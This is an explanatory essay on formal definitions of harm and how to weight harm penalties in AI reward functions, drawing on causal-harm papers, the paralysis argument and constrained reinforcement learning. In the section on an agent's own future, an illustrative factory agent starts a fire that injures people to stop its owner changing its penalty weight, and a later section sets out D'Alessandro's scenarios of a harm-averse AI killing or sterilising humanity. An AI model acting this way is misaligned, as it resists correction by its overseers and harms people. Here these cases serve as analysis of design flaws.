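The paper's main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It will hit that car within 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car can either do nothing or steer into the safety fence. It steers into the fence and injures Bob. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. The default utility is 1.

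H1 is met because 0.5 is below 1. To test H2, the modeller changes the act to doing nothing but holds fixed the fact that Bob's car didn't hit the other one. Bob is then unhurt, so his utility is 1. H2 is therefore met as well, because steering into the fence rather than doing nothing caused Bob to be injured rather than unhurt, and so the car harmed him.

A third condition, H3, accounts for the fact that doing nothing would really have led to a worse crash. Under H3, an act is strictly harmful only if the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would have left the person at least as well off. Doing nothing would have given Bob a utility of 0, so steering into the fence was harmful but not strictly harmful, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob claims that he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option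 and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

### From a verdict to an amount

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this definition into a number. For an actual outcome o and a better outcome o′ that meets the causal test, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

If several contrasts pass the test, the harm is the largest of the resulting numbers. The min term limits the comparison to what was achievable. Suppose a customer has a $100 bill, a 20% tip is standard, and each dollar of tip is worth 0.01 to the waiter. If the customer has only $5 and tips $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, even though the waiter would prefer $30.

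For the self-driving car, steering into the fence does min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5 units of harm. Doing nothing would lead to an outcome of 0, and its best contrast is the fence, so the harm would also be min(1, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5. A car that only minimised this measure would have no reason to prefer a mild injury to a severe one. H3 would break the tie, because the strict harm is 0 for the fence and 0.5 for doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues leave H3 out of their quantitative work because they say it rarely matters, but it matters in their own main example. Including Bob's utility in the objective, as Richens and colleagues do, would also break the tie.

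When outcomes are uncertain, the simplest approach is to multiply the harm in each possible situation by its probability and add up the results. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery has a 90% chance of a full cure (1) and a 10% chance of death (0). With a default utility of 1, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.45 for medication and 0.05 for surgery. (The paper's calculation gives 0.5 and 0.1 because it measures each outcome against the default alone.) With a default of 0.5, which might suit a patient who has grown used to the medication, medication does no harm and surgery still has an expected harm of 0.05. An agent that puts avoiding harm first would therefore operate with the first default but not with the second.

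Beckers and colleagues also let the agent adjust the probabilities with a weighting function. In their example, the chance of a fatal accident on a trip is one in a million at the speed limit and half that at 80% of the limit. Arriving on time is worth 1, arriving late 0.9, and dying −1,000,000. With a default of 1, expected harm is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, yet most people prefer a car that drives at the limit. If the weighting function treats the chances of death as zero, the harm at the limit falls to zero and the calculation matches that preference.

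That is a reasonable model of how drivers behave, but a dangerous rule for a manufacturer, because a company with millions of cars can expect some of those deaths to happen. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers would have to decide how closely to follow the weights people actually use. Richens and colleagues object that the weights have no systematic basis.

### Adding harm across people

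The obvious way to measure harm to a society is to add up the harm to each person. Beckers and colleagues think this improves on maximising total utility. In a familiar example, a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues take everyone's current health as the default and conclude that killing Billy harms him, while sparing him harms nobody.

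The conclusion that sparing Billy does not harm the five patients depends on an unstated choice of their default. The patients will die without the organs. If their default is to stay alive, they fall below it, and operating on Billy would have prevented that, so sparing him meets both H1 and H2 for each of them. Under the definition, sparing Billy then harms five people, while operating harms one. To get the intended answer, the modeller has to set the patients' default at the level of someone who dies for lack of a transplant.

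A plain sum also ignores how harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty, α, if the average harm in some listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than β. Suppose a policy does 1 unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, so the average is 0.01. If all 1,000 belong to a listed minority of 5,000, that group's average is 0.2. With β = 0.1 and α = 500, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,500. If the same policy harmed 1,000 people at random, the minority's average would be close to 0.01 and no penalty would apply. Somebody has to list the groups in advance, and the list could include every very small group, which would also protect Billy.

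The philosopher Alastair Norcross raises a different problem, in which three common judgements form a circle. Most people think one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. They also think exposing 5 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death is worse than one death. Yet they would let 5 million people with headaches drive to a pharmacy at that same risk, which suggests that the headaches are worse than the risk. Beckers and colleagues explain the circle by saying that people weight the two risks differently. People exaggerate the risk from poisonous gas, which Norcross uses to illustrate the second judgement, and ignore the familiar risk of driving. This explains the judgements, but five people would be expected to die in either case.

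### Following only some of the causal paths

Richens and colleagues use a different method, path-specific harm, to fix how their own formula handles preemption. They still compare the act with the default, but count only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. They hold anything the act affects by another path at its actual value.

In one example by Richens and colleagues, Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1. Eve was about to steal both dollars, but she can't rob Bob once someone else has. Richens and colleagues compare the theft with a default in which Alice doesn't steal. To find the theft's direct harm, they ignore its effect on Eve, so Eve doesn't rob Bob in the default either.

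| Measure | Bob's money in the comparison | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | $0, because Eve robs him | 0 |
| Path-specific formula | $2, because Eve's behaviour stays fixed | 1 |
| Beckers and colleagues, default utility of 2 | $2, with Eve's behaviour held fixed | 1 |
| The same, counting only strict harm | $0 in the real alternative | 0 |

If Alice were an agent that earned 1 unit of reward per stolen dollar, she would keep the whole reward under the original formula at any λ. Under either measure that gives a harm of 1, she would steal only if λ was below 1.

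Richens and colleagues then change the story but keep the equations. Eve has captured Bob and will torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, but can shoot Bob first so that he dies quickly. Surviving is worth 2 to him, dying quickly 1 and dying under torture 0. The numbers in the table stay the same, but many people who think the thief harmed Bob would say that the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues use the path-specific formula for the theft and the original one for the shooting. The rival definition could also separate the cases, by lowering the default utility to 1 for the shooting. Either way, somebody has to decide what the formula should return in each case, and an agent acting alone would need a rule for doing that.

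*A Causal Analysis of Harm* similarly objects that choosing the paths lets the modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers always have to choose a comparison and a set of paths when measuring a treatment's effect, and that these choices are part of the question being asked. They usually exclude paths that run through other people's decisions.

Their main objection to the rival definition is that it counts some harmless choices as harmful. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank can try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and a second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the modeller has the officer attempt a rescue while holding fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. The definition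 therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. H3 doesn't rule this case out, because a real rescue attempt would have left the soldier just as badly off.

A single default utility can also give the wrong result when two people affect the same victim. Suppose Bob has $100, a thief takes $50, and a friend then gives him $50. If his default is $100, he doesn't end up below it, so the thief counts as having done no harm. For the theft to count as a $50 harm, the default would have to be at least $150, which is more than Bob ever had.

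The two definitions also give different results for the treatments that each cure 80% of patients. As before, the table treats patients' responses as independent. It uses being cured as the rival definition's default.

| | Harmed, Richens and colleagues | Harmed, Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |

Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and Beckers and colleagues count all of them as harmed, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 also leaves 20% dead, but only four-fifths of those would have survived on treatment 2, so 16% count as harmed. Without treatment, half of patients die, and one treatment or the other would have saved 92% of them, which gives the 46%.

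Beckers and colleagues think it absurd to count leaving everyone untreated as harmless. This would be a serious fault in an agent that only minimised harm, but Richens and colleagues subtract harm from the patients' utility, and their agent still prefers treatment 2 to no treatment if λ is below 3. Richens and colleagues object that the rival measure compares each patient's outcome with the outcome under the best treatment for that patient, though nobody could have known which treatment that was. Doctors would normally call treatment 1 less effective for some patients rather than harmful to them.

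In their comparison of the two approaches, Beckers and colleagues don't discuss the drowning soldier, but they do address the objection that their measure is too hard to compute. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the model contains 30 other facts, there are about a billion combinations of them to consider holding fixed for each alternative act. They expect most practical models to be small, and large ones to contain symmetries that shorten the search. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes. Beckers and colleagues also point out that using only the but-for test, which they think is often sufficient, makes the calculation much faster. But that test can't detect preemption, so the faster version would again let the drone bomb the refugees without a penalty.

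## Harm caused and harm not prevented

In the factory town, ten people will fall ill this year whichever plant the agent builds. Suppose the agent has money for only one project and could instead fund a clinic, which would earn nothing but keep those ten people healthy. Designers could make the penalty cover every new illness in the town, or only illnesses that would not have occurred if the agent had built nothing.

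| | Build nothing | Clinic | Clean plant | Cheap plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| New illnesses | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Illnesses caused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Score with every illness penalised, λ = 2 | −20 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Score with every illness penalised, λ = 4 | −40 | 0 | −10 | −70 |
| Score with caused illness penalised, λ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Score with caused illness penalised, λ = 4 | 0 | 0 | 30 | −30 |

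If the penalty covers every illness, the agent builds the clean plant at λ = 2, but above λ = 3 it abandons its task and opens the clinic. If the penalty covers only illness the agent causes, it builds the clean plant in both cases and has no reason to help the ten at any weight.

Designers can also use two weights:

score = task reward − λc × caused harm − λu × unprevented harm

With λc = 6 and λu = 1, the clean plant scores 20, the clinic 0 and the cheap plant −80. If the agent could build the clean plant and also vaccinate the ten people for 5 units of its earnings, it would do both, for a score of 25. A small λu makes the agent help when helping costs little. But the penalty for unprevented harm grows with the number of people in need. If the clinic could save 100 people instead of ten, the clean plant would score 30 − 100 = −70, and the agent would drop its task even at λu = 1.

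### Doing and allowing

Setting λc above λu resembles the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) illustrate the doctrine with a case from Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide, and can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver should stop, even though the five will then drown.

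The doctrine doesn't fully explain that judgement, because driving on would also benefit the five. Following Shelly Kagan, MacAskill and Mogensen add a harm–benefit asymmetry, on which reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for giving others benefits of the same size. With the two weights, the penalty is λc for driving on and 5λu for stopping, so the agent stops only if λc is more than five times λu. If λc were six times λu, the agent would stop when five lives were at stake but drive on when seven were. Anyone who thinks the driver should stop however many people are drowning needs a hard constraint instead of weights.

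The distinction between caused and unprevented harm depends on the default action, and it also doesn't match the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In a case from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate if you lie still. If lying still is the default action, you cause no harm by staying there. Yet MacAskill and Mogensen think it implausible that you would merely be allowing the death. In another case, an arms trader sells weapons to a brutal dictator who would otherwise buy them from a competitor. The sale makes no difference to the victims, so the caused harm is zero, but most people would say that the trader takes an active part in their deaths.

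Bennett proposed a test that doesn't need a default action. A person makes something happen if explaining it requires a fact about her behaviour that rules out most of the ways she could have moved. Lying on someone's chest rules out most movements, so the test gives the expected answer in the earthquake case. In another case, Henry is daydreaming in a sealed room. If he stays still, dust will settle on a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, but almost any movement would prevent it. The test implies that Henry makes Bill die if he stays still, though many philosophers think he only lets it happen.

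A program could apply Bennett's test by counting the agent's available actions, but the answer would depend on how the designers divided them up. If a robot has one command for staying still and one for moving, staying still rules out half of its options. If the designers split the move command into 99 directions, staying still rules out 99% of them, although the robot's abilities haven't changed.

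### Other people's harm and the agent's own future

A duty to prevent all harm, like the inaction clause in Asimov's First Law, gives an agent reasons to control people's lives. Suppose a town's residents suffer 40 sports injuries a year. If every injury counts, an agent that can close the sports fields gains 40λ by doing so. The residents' lost enjoyment counts against the closure only if the reward or the measure of harm includes it. Penalising only the harm an agent causes removes this incentive, but under that penalty alone, a robot beside a pond has no reason to spend a minute pulling out a drowning child.

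An agent could have a rule against doing harm itself, or a goal of minimising the harm done by anyone, including the harm people do to each other. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) describes the best-known puzzle about this choice, the paradox of deontology: if killing is so bad, why not kill one person to prevent five other killings? The usual answer is that moral rules are agent-relative, meaning that they limit what each agent may do but don't require it to minimise the total number of violations.

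That answer leaves open what an agent should do about its own future violations. Some philosophers hold that a person should commit a smaller wrong now to avoid committing larger ones later. Suppose the factory agent's owner plans to set λ to zero next year, after which the agent will build the cheap plant. The agent can prevent the change by starting a fire that injures three people, and it would then build the clean plant. With the present weight of λ = 2 and both years added together, starting the fire scores 30 − 6 = 24 and waiting scores 50 − 40 = 10, so the agent starts the fire.

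Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over time, so a harm penalty in the reward function by default rewards the agent for minimising the total harm it causes. This causes no problem as long as the agent can choose to behave well later. It becomes dangerous if the agent plans far enough ahead to expect someone to change or misuse it, and still counts the resulting harm as its own.

### The paralysis argument

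Even a rule limited to the agent's own harm may forbid almost everything. MacAskill and Mogensen argue for this conclusion in order to put pressure on the doctrines that lead to it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Almost any act may change who will exist. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg.
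2. The people who exist as a result will hurt some people and help others. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal. Eventually someone will die young because of the drive, and someone else will escape death because of it.
3. A person who drives counts as doing these remote harms, while a person who sits at home merely allows whatever harms occur.
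4. Doing harm is worse than allowing it.
5. There is no matching difference for benefits. If you can use a vial of medicine to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five, you should let the five be saved. Doing good yourself therefore has no special weight that could make up for the special badness of doing harm.
6. When outcomes are uncertain, people should weigh each one by its probability.
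7. Over the long run, an act's remote effects matter far more than its foreseeable ones.

It follows that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday life to being offered $1 to roll a pair of enchanted dice that may save a life or kill someone, with no reason to expect one rather than the other. They think anyone who accepts the usual asymmetries should refuse to roll.

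The objective V = U − λh produces the same result. Suppose a trip to the shops brings a benefit of 1, and its remote effects kill 100 people who would otherwise have lived and save 100 who would otherwise have died. If each life counts as 1 and staying at home is the default, the trip scores 1 + 100 − 100 − 100λ, or 1 − 100λ. The agent stays at home if λ is above 0.01. An agent whose causal model left out the remote effects would still go, so improving its model would make it less willing to act.

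### Ways out of paralysis

One remedy, recommended by the philosopher James Lenman, is to ignore effects that nobody could foresee, but it is hard to say what counts as unforeseeable. If an agent ignored every outcome with a probability below one in a million, it would press a button that had a slightly smaller chance than that of killing a million people. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that any sensible cut-off has to depend on how bad the outcome would be, so the agent would still have to weigh unlikely harms.

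Designers could instead exclude harms that result from other people's choices. Path-specific harm, the method that Richens and colleagues use for cases of preemption, usually does this and would remove most of the shopper's remote harms. But it would also exclude the harm done by the arms trader, whose weapons kill only because the dictator decides to use them.

An action can count as doing harm even if the causal chain is long and tangled. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a stage magician's sealed box, in which millions of unknown mechanisms connect a button to the death of a person in the front row. Someone who presses the button knowing that it will kill that person has killed them.

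The non-identity problem limits the argument less than it appears to. The counterfactual formula has no comparison for people who exist only because of the act, but most of the harm at issue falls on people who would have existed anyway, such as a pedestrian hit by a driver who exists only because of the act. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by an act also owes their existence to it.

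Unruh offers a more promising reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). If an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, given what was known beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. As far as the shopper knows, the trip is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. D'Alessandro thinks this is the correct response to the paralysis argument.

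In a harm penalty, designers could put Unruh's idea into practice by averaging before looking for losses:

harm = Σ max(0, expected utility under the default − expected utility under the action)

The sum adds up the harm to each person. Each person's expected utility is the same whether or not the shopper goes out, so the remote harm is zero. If the agent killed people chosen by lottery, everyone's risk would rise slightly, and the sum would still include the expected deaths.

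With this change, the counterfactual formula would miss the harm it was designed to detect. The two treatments with the same recovery rate both improve every patient's chances, so both would score zero harm. The agent would no longer have a reason to avoid the treatment that kills some patients who would have lived untreated.

MacAskill and Mogensen raise another difficulty, using a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance with an AI that will not brake for a pedestrian when stopping would cause a greater number of patients on board to die. All residents are equally likely to need the ambulance and equally likely to be in its way, so buying it might improve everyone's prospects. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would still be wrong. The averaged formula gives a harm of zero if the town applies it before the purchase, but a large harm if the ambulance applies it while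 approaching a particular pedestrian, because her risk is by then very high. Designers who adopt this reply therefore have to decide when the agent should calculate the risk.

*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that paralysis follows only if the harm–benefit asymmetry is very strong. If the benefits in a typical life far outweigh the harms, a moderate asymmetry would still permit acts that affect who is born. This objection works against a simple weighing of harms and benefits, but it overlooks that if the shopper stays at home, other people will be born, with about the same mixture of good and bad in their lives. The benefits therefore cancel out, whatever their size, and the only difference is that by going out the shopper does the harms instead of allowing them.

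MacAskill and Mogensen suggest that people could escape paralysis by devoting their lives to future generations, though few would welcome this. An act aimed at improving the very long-term future, such as reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic, might do enough expected good to outweigh its remote harms. The forum post objects that any act that makes a long human future more likely also leads to enormous numbers of harms, so the same reasoning would forbid it. Unlike in the shopping trip, the ratio of benefits to harms matters here, because without the act there might be no later generations to enjoy the benefits.

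An AI built to obey the law could face a similar problem. Suppose a rule forbids any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of making someone die sooner than if the AI had done nothing. If small acts change who steps into the road and when, almost every act breaks the rule. Applying the limit to each person separately would let the AI act, since its effect on any one person's chances is tiny. But that version would also permit a lottery that killed 50 randomly chosen residents of a city of a million, because each resident's risk would be only 1 in 20,000. A further limit on total deaths would prevent the lottery, but the remote effects of the AI's acts would exceed that limit too unless it could subtract the deaths it averted.

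### Whether a harm-averse AI would be safe

Deontological theories judge acts partly by rules and duties as well as by results. Many include strong rules against harm, so they look like a natural choice for a safe AI. D'Alessandro argues that a system could follow a respectable deontological theory and still endanger humanity. The argument starts from the harm–benefit asymmetry and reaches anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. Creating a person harms them by causing pain and benefits them by causing pleasure. If harmful acts are permissible only when their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms, and the benefits of a typical life are not, then creating people is impermissible.

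An AI that accepted this conclusion might refuse to help anyone have children, or switch itself off. D'Alessandro replies that its owners would probably replace it, and describes two ways a less passive system could be dangerous. A system that minimised its own future wrongs might expect people to use it to create 10²³ or more new lives, for instance by settling other galaxies. It could then judge killing the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now to be the smaller wrong. A system that refused to commit any wrong might still prefer that nobody else did, and look for permissible ways to bring that about. It could try to persuade a small group of leaders that humanity should die out, or sterilise everyone if its rules didn't class that as a serious violation.

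The argument is weaker against a modest harm weight. Suppose a typical life contains 100 units of good and 20 of bad. Creating that life is permissible as long as harm has less than five times the weight of benefit. With a weight of two, the total is 100 − 40 = 60. D'Alessandro considers a weight of two but worries that the theory would start to look like consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. That is a problem for a philosopher defending deontology, but an engineer can use whichever weight produces acceptable behaviour.

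The first step also depends on the definition of harm. If designers use the counterfactual formula and leave out people who would not otherwise exist, creating someone can't harm that person, though it can still lead to others being harmed. Killing everyone alive would cause enormous harm. The system would choose to do so only if it also added up the harm it would cause over a very long future, including harm its owners later made it cause.

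D'Alessandro claims only that standard deontology isn't necessarily safe, and doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. The examples are still useful to designers because each depends on a feature that a harm penalty could easily contain: a high weight on harm, a total that includes the agent's future acts, or a goal of preventing violations by others.

Some other deontological theories deny that harms to different people add up, and one version would settle conflicts by tossing a coin weighted by the number of people on each side. A system following that version would have a one-in-three chance of choosing extinction over the loss of half of humanity. A penalty that adds up harm across people avoids this problem.

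### Penalising only violations of rights

Designers can also narrow what the penalty covers. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that AI systems should respect negative rights, which protect people from interference. These include the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. Positive rights, such as a right to education, entitle people to receive something. Bajgar and Horenovsky regard the state as the natural provider of these and see no reason to require every AI system to provide healthcare or pensions.

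In the factory town, the cheap plant's fumes could violate residents' right to security of the person. The clean plant violates nobody's rights, and the agent has no duty to open the clinic. A penalty on caused illness gives the same result, but here the agent reaches it by predicting how a court or similar body would judge its conduct. Conduct counts as respecting human rights if that body would rule that it did.

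A classifier would estimate the probability that a plan violates a right and the severity of the violation. The agent would subtract the expected penalty from its reward, so a risk to a person's finger would reduce the reward less than an equal risk to a person's life. A filter would also block any plan whose expected penalty exceeded a set limit. Bajgar and Horenovsky want that limit to be extremely low but above zero, since practically every action carries some risk and a limit of zero would leave the agent able to do almost nothing. They cite American road deaths, about 1.3 a year for every 10,000 vehicles, as an imperfect guide to the risks that societies accept.

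Relying on courts may help with remote effects, because a court is unlikely to blame a shopper for a road death three generations later. Courts also allow for exceptions that a plain count of harm would miss, such as killing in self-defence, which may be lawful, and they weigh free speech against privacy according to the circumstances. However, existing human rights law deals mostly with governments, and past judgments may reflect the prejudices of their time. The proposal also depends on a classifier that can detect violations in unfamiliar situations. Bajgar and Horenovsky found that the language model GPT-3 could do this to some extent, but not reliably.

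Penalising only the AI's own actions doesn't entirely solve the problem of future violations. Bajgar and Horenovsky describe their expected penalty as an estimate of the penalties the AI's policy will incur from now on, so the AI could still gain by violating one right today to avoid violating several later. The filter would stop it only if today's violation put the whole plan above the limit.

### Limiting the agent's own acts

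A stricter approach is to forbid certain acts without giving the agent a goal of preventing them. The designers remove the forbidden acts from the agent's options, as Weld and Etzioni did with their "dont-disturb" constraints, rather than penalising them in the reward function. The agent then chooses the highest-scoring option that remains.

At each step, the rule applies only to what the agent is about to do. If injuring people is on the list, the factory agent can't start the fire, even to stop its owner from changing λ. It will accept the change, and 20 people may fall ill as a result. A designer might accept that risk because an agent that breaks its rules whenever it predicts a greater harm is safe only if its predictions are accurate. If killing is on the list, the agent can't kill, whatever it predicts about 10²³ future lives.

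Prevention isn't a goal even within these limits. If the agent had to minimise future violations without committing any itself, it would still search for unlisted ways to stop other people, such as mass persuasion. Without that goal, it has no reason to do this, but it also has no reason to warn anyone about a violation it foresees. Designers who want warnings would have to ask for them as a separate task.

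The agent can always obey a list of forbidden acts if the list never forbids refusing to act. That works for a system that answers questions or manages investments, but not for a driverless car at speed. Designers also have to decide how likely an injury must be before the list forbids an act, since almost any journey might end in injury.

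## How much the penalty should weigh

A harm penalty needs no cut-off for risk, because the agent weighs every risk against the task reward. But with any finite harm weight λ, the agent will cause harm if the task reward it gains outweighs the penalty.

At λ = 2, the factory agent turns down the cheap plant, which earns 50, but would build it if it earned more than 70. Raising λ to 1,000 moves that threshold to 20,030 but doesn't remove it.

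### The price of a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out how heavily published reward functions penalise a collision. They compared the scores for a car that stays parked, one that arrives safely and one that crashes halfway. Of the nine reward functions published in enough detail to test, seven scored the crash above staying parked.

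To find how much risk a function accepts, they solved for the chance of arriving, p, at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Suppose a 10 km trip scores 100 if the car arrives, 0 if it stays parked and −900 if it crashes. Then p is 0.9, so the function favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in ten, or about once every 95 km. By this test, none of the nine functions demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

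Designers can also start with the crash rate people would accept and solve for the crash's score. If that rate is one crash per million kilometres, the crash in this example has to score about −10 million.

A penalty that large can stop an agent from learning to drive at all, because it crashes often at first and soon finds that staying parked scores better. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a small weight and raising it as the driving improves, until it reaches the value the designers endorse.

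### Weights set by hand and weights taken from models

Most designers choose a weight by trial and error. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a medical drone should lose 10 points for each minute of delay rather than 50. They propose replacing the programmer's guess with a model that specialists in the field already use. For a drone carrying a defibrillator, they use a curve that gives the patient's chance of survival after t minutes as 0.549 × t^(−0.584). Survival falls from 55% at one minute to 37% at two, but only from about 15% at nine minutes to 14% at ten. A flat 10 points a minute would penalise both extra minutes equally.

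The experimenters tested the idea on simulated drones crossing a 20-by-20 grid. In each of three tasks, they compared a reward function based on a model with five that a programmer wrote by hand.

- On a flight over a game reserve, the model-based agent disturbed no animals on any of five grids, while the hand-written functions often let the drone scare them away.
- When the drone carried emergency aid, the model-based agent relieved more total damage than the hand-written average on four grids out of five, but on some grids the best hand-written function beat it.
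- With the defibrillator, it only matched the best hand-written rule, which took off one point per step.

The success in the game reserve was probably due as much to better information as to better weights, because the ecological model and the hand-written rule marked different squares as harmful.

The programmer also had to choose the most important number in the models. The survival curve shows how one delay compares with another, but Rigley and colleagues set the reward for finishing the flight, 50 points, by hand. Similarly, the factory agent could use medical data to compare a week of coughing with a fatal lung disease, but not to determine how much profit either is worth.

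The same weight can also have very different effects in two versions of one algorithm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent lost points for stepping on lava, with penalty weights from 0 to 1. When the experimenters put the penalty directly into the reward, a weight of 0.01 already cut visits to lava almost to the minimum. When they instead combined the reward and the penalty at a later stage of the calculation, visits fell gradually as the weight rose.

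### A limit instead of a price

Designers who know how much harm they will tolerate can state that amount and let the training procedure find the weight. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, a step-by-step decision problem with a limit on some expected cost:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total task reward, C the total harm and d the limit. The usual way to solve it is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, in a formula known as the Lagrangian:

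L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

Training adjusts the policy π to make L large and adjusts λ, which can't go below zero, to make L small. After each round, the procedure measures the average harm, C̄, and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), λ is learned in this method, and it rises while harm is above the limit and can fall once the policy is safe.

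Suppose the factory agent trains in a simulator with a limit of 5 illnesses, η = 0.05 and a starting weight of zero, and builds the clean plant when the scores tie.

| Round | λ | Plant built | Illnesses caused | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Cheap | 20 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Cheap | 20 | +0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | Clean | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | Clean | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | Clean | 0 | −0.25 |
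| 6 | 0.75 | Cheap | 20 | +0.75 |

Rounds 3 to 6 then repeat for ever. The agent builds the cheap plant in one round out of four, so the average is exactly 5 illnesses. But if training stops at round 6, the finished agent builds the cheap plant every time.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that such swings make agents break their limits during training. The ordinary update adjusts the penalty's weight only in response to accumulated violations. Their version also responds to the size of the current violation and whether it is growing or shrinking, which damps the swings.

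*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a proof that, with unlimited data, the method converges on the best policy that respects the limit. In the factory, that policy builds the cheap plant with a probability of one in four and earns 35 on average. No fixed weight would make this policy score higher than every other. At λ = 1 the two plants tie, so every mixture of them scores 30. At any other weight one plant scores higher, and the agent always builds that one.

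### Constraints compared with fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is the wrong default for any non-negotiable requirement. Part of their case is a mathematical example. Suppose a system must minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. If the designer replaces the limit with a fixed penalty and minimises cos x + c sin x, the minimum always falls at one end of the range, so no value of c gives π/6. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. When c is above 1, it is at 0, which respects the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary.

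This argument is weaker in reinforcement learning, where a policy can reach results between the extremes by choosing at random, as the factory agent did. Their other arguments apply fully. A weight sets a rate of exchange, so designers have to train a system to find out how much harm a given weight allows, and retrain it if that is too much. A weight also makes it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed. Lowering λ from 1.2 to 0.9 looks like routine tuning, while people can see and challenge a decision to raise the permitted number of illnesses from 5 to 8.

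In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adjustable weight, and 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

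They also accept that a system can meet a limit in training and break it on new data, and that a penalty suits a quantity that people want less of but that has no clear threshold. Whether harm has a clear threshold depends on the case. A regulator may have set a legal limit on a factory's emissions, but few people would want to name an acceptable number of deaths.

Results from 2026 slightly favour adjustable weights. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared adjustable and fixed weights on the same trained networks. The adjustable weight lowered the average violation rate by 0.010, 0.022 and 0.023 in three environments. But in one environment it also lowered the reward, and in another the fixed weight was so weak that it did almost nothing. *OSIL* (2026) found that an adjustable weight produced safer policies than a fixed one on a simulated navigation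 task, but the designers still had to choose a setting for it, and the results were sensitive to that choice.

Stating a limit doesn't ensure that the agent keeps to it, either. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a goal without breaking safety rules. The limit was an average of 25 violations per episode (one complete run of the task). On the one task where they tested all five standard algorithms, four averaged between 47 and 55 violations. The fifth averaged 19 but hardly did the task. Its return was 2.9, while the best of the others reached more than 25. The stated limit at least made these failures plain, which is the advantage Ramirez and colleagues claim for it.

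### Rare and grave harms

An agent can keep expected harm within a limit and still risk a catastrophe. If the limit in the factory town is one expected death, a plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 1,000 inhabitants satisfies it. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that causes no violations in 90 episodes and 100 violations in each of the other ten. It averages 10 violations per episode, well within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten has four times as many violations as the limit.

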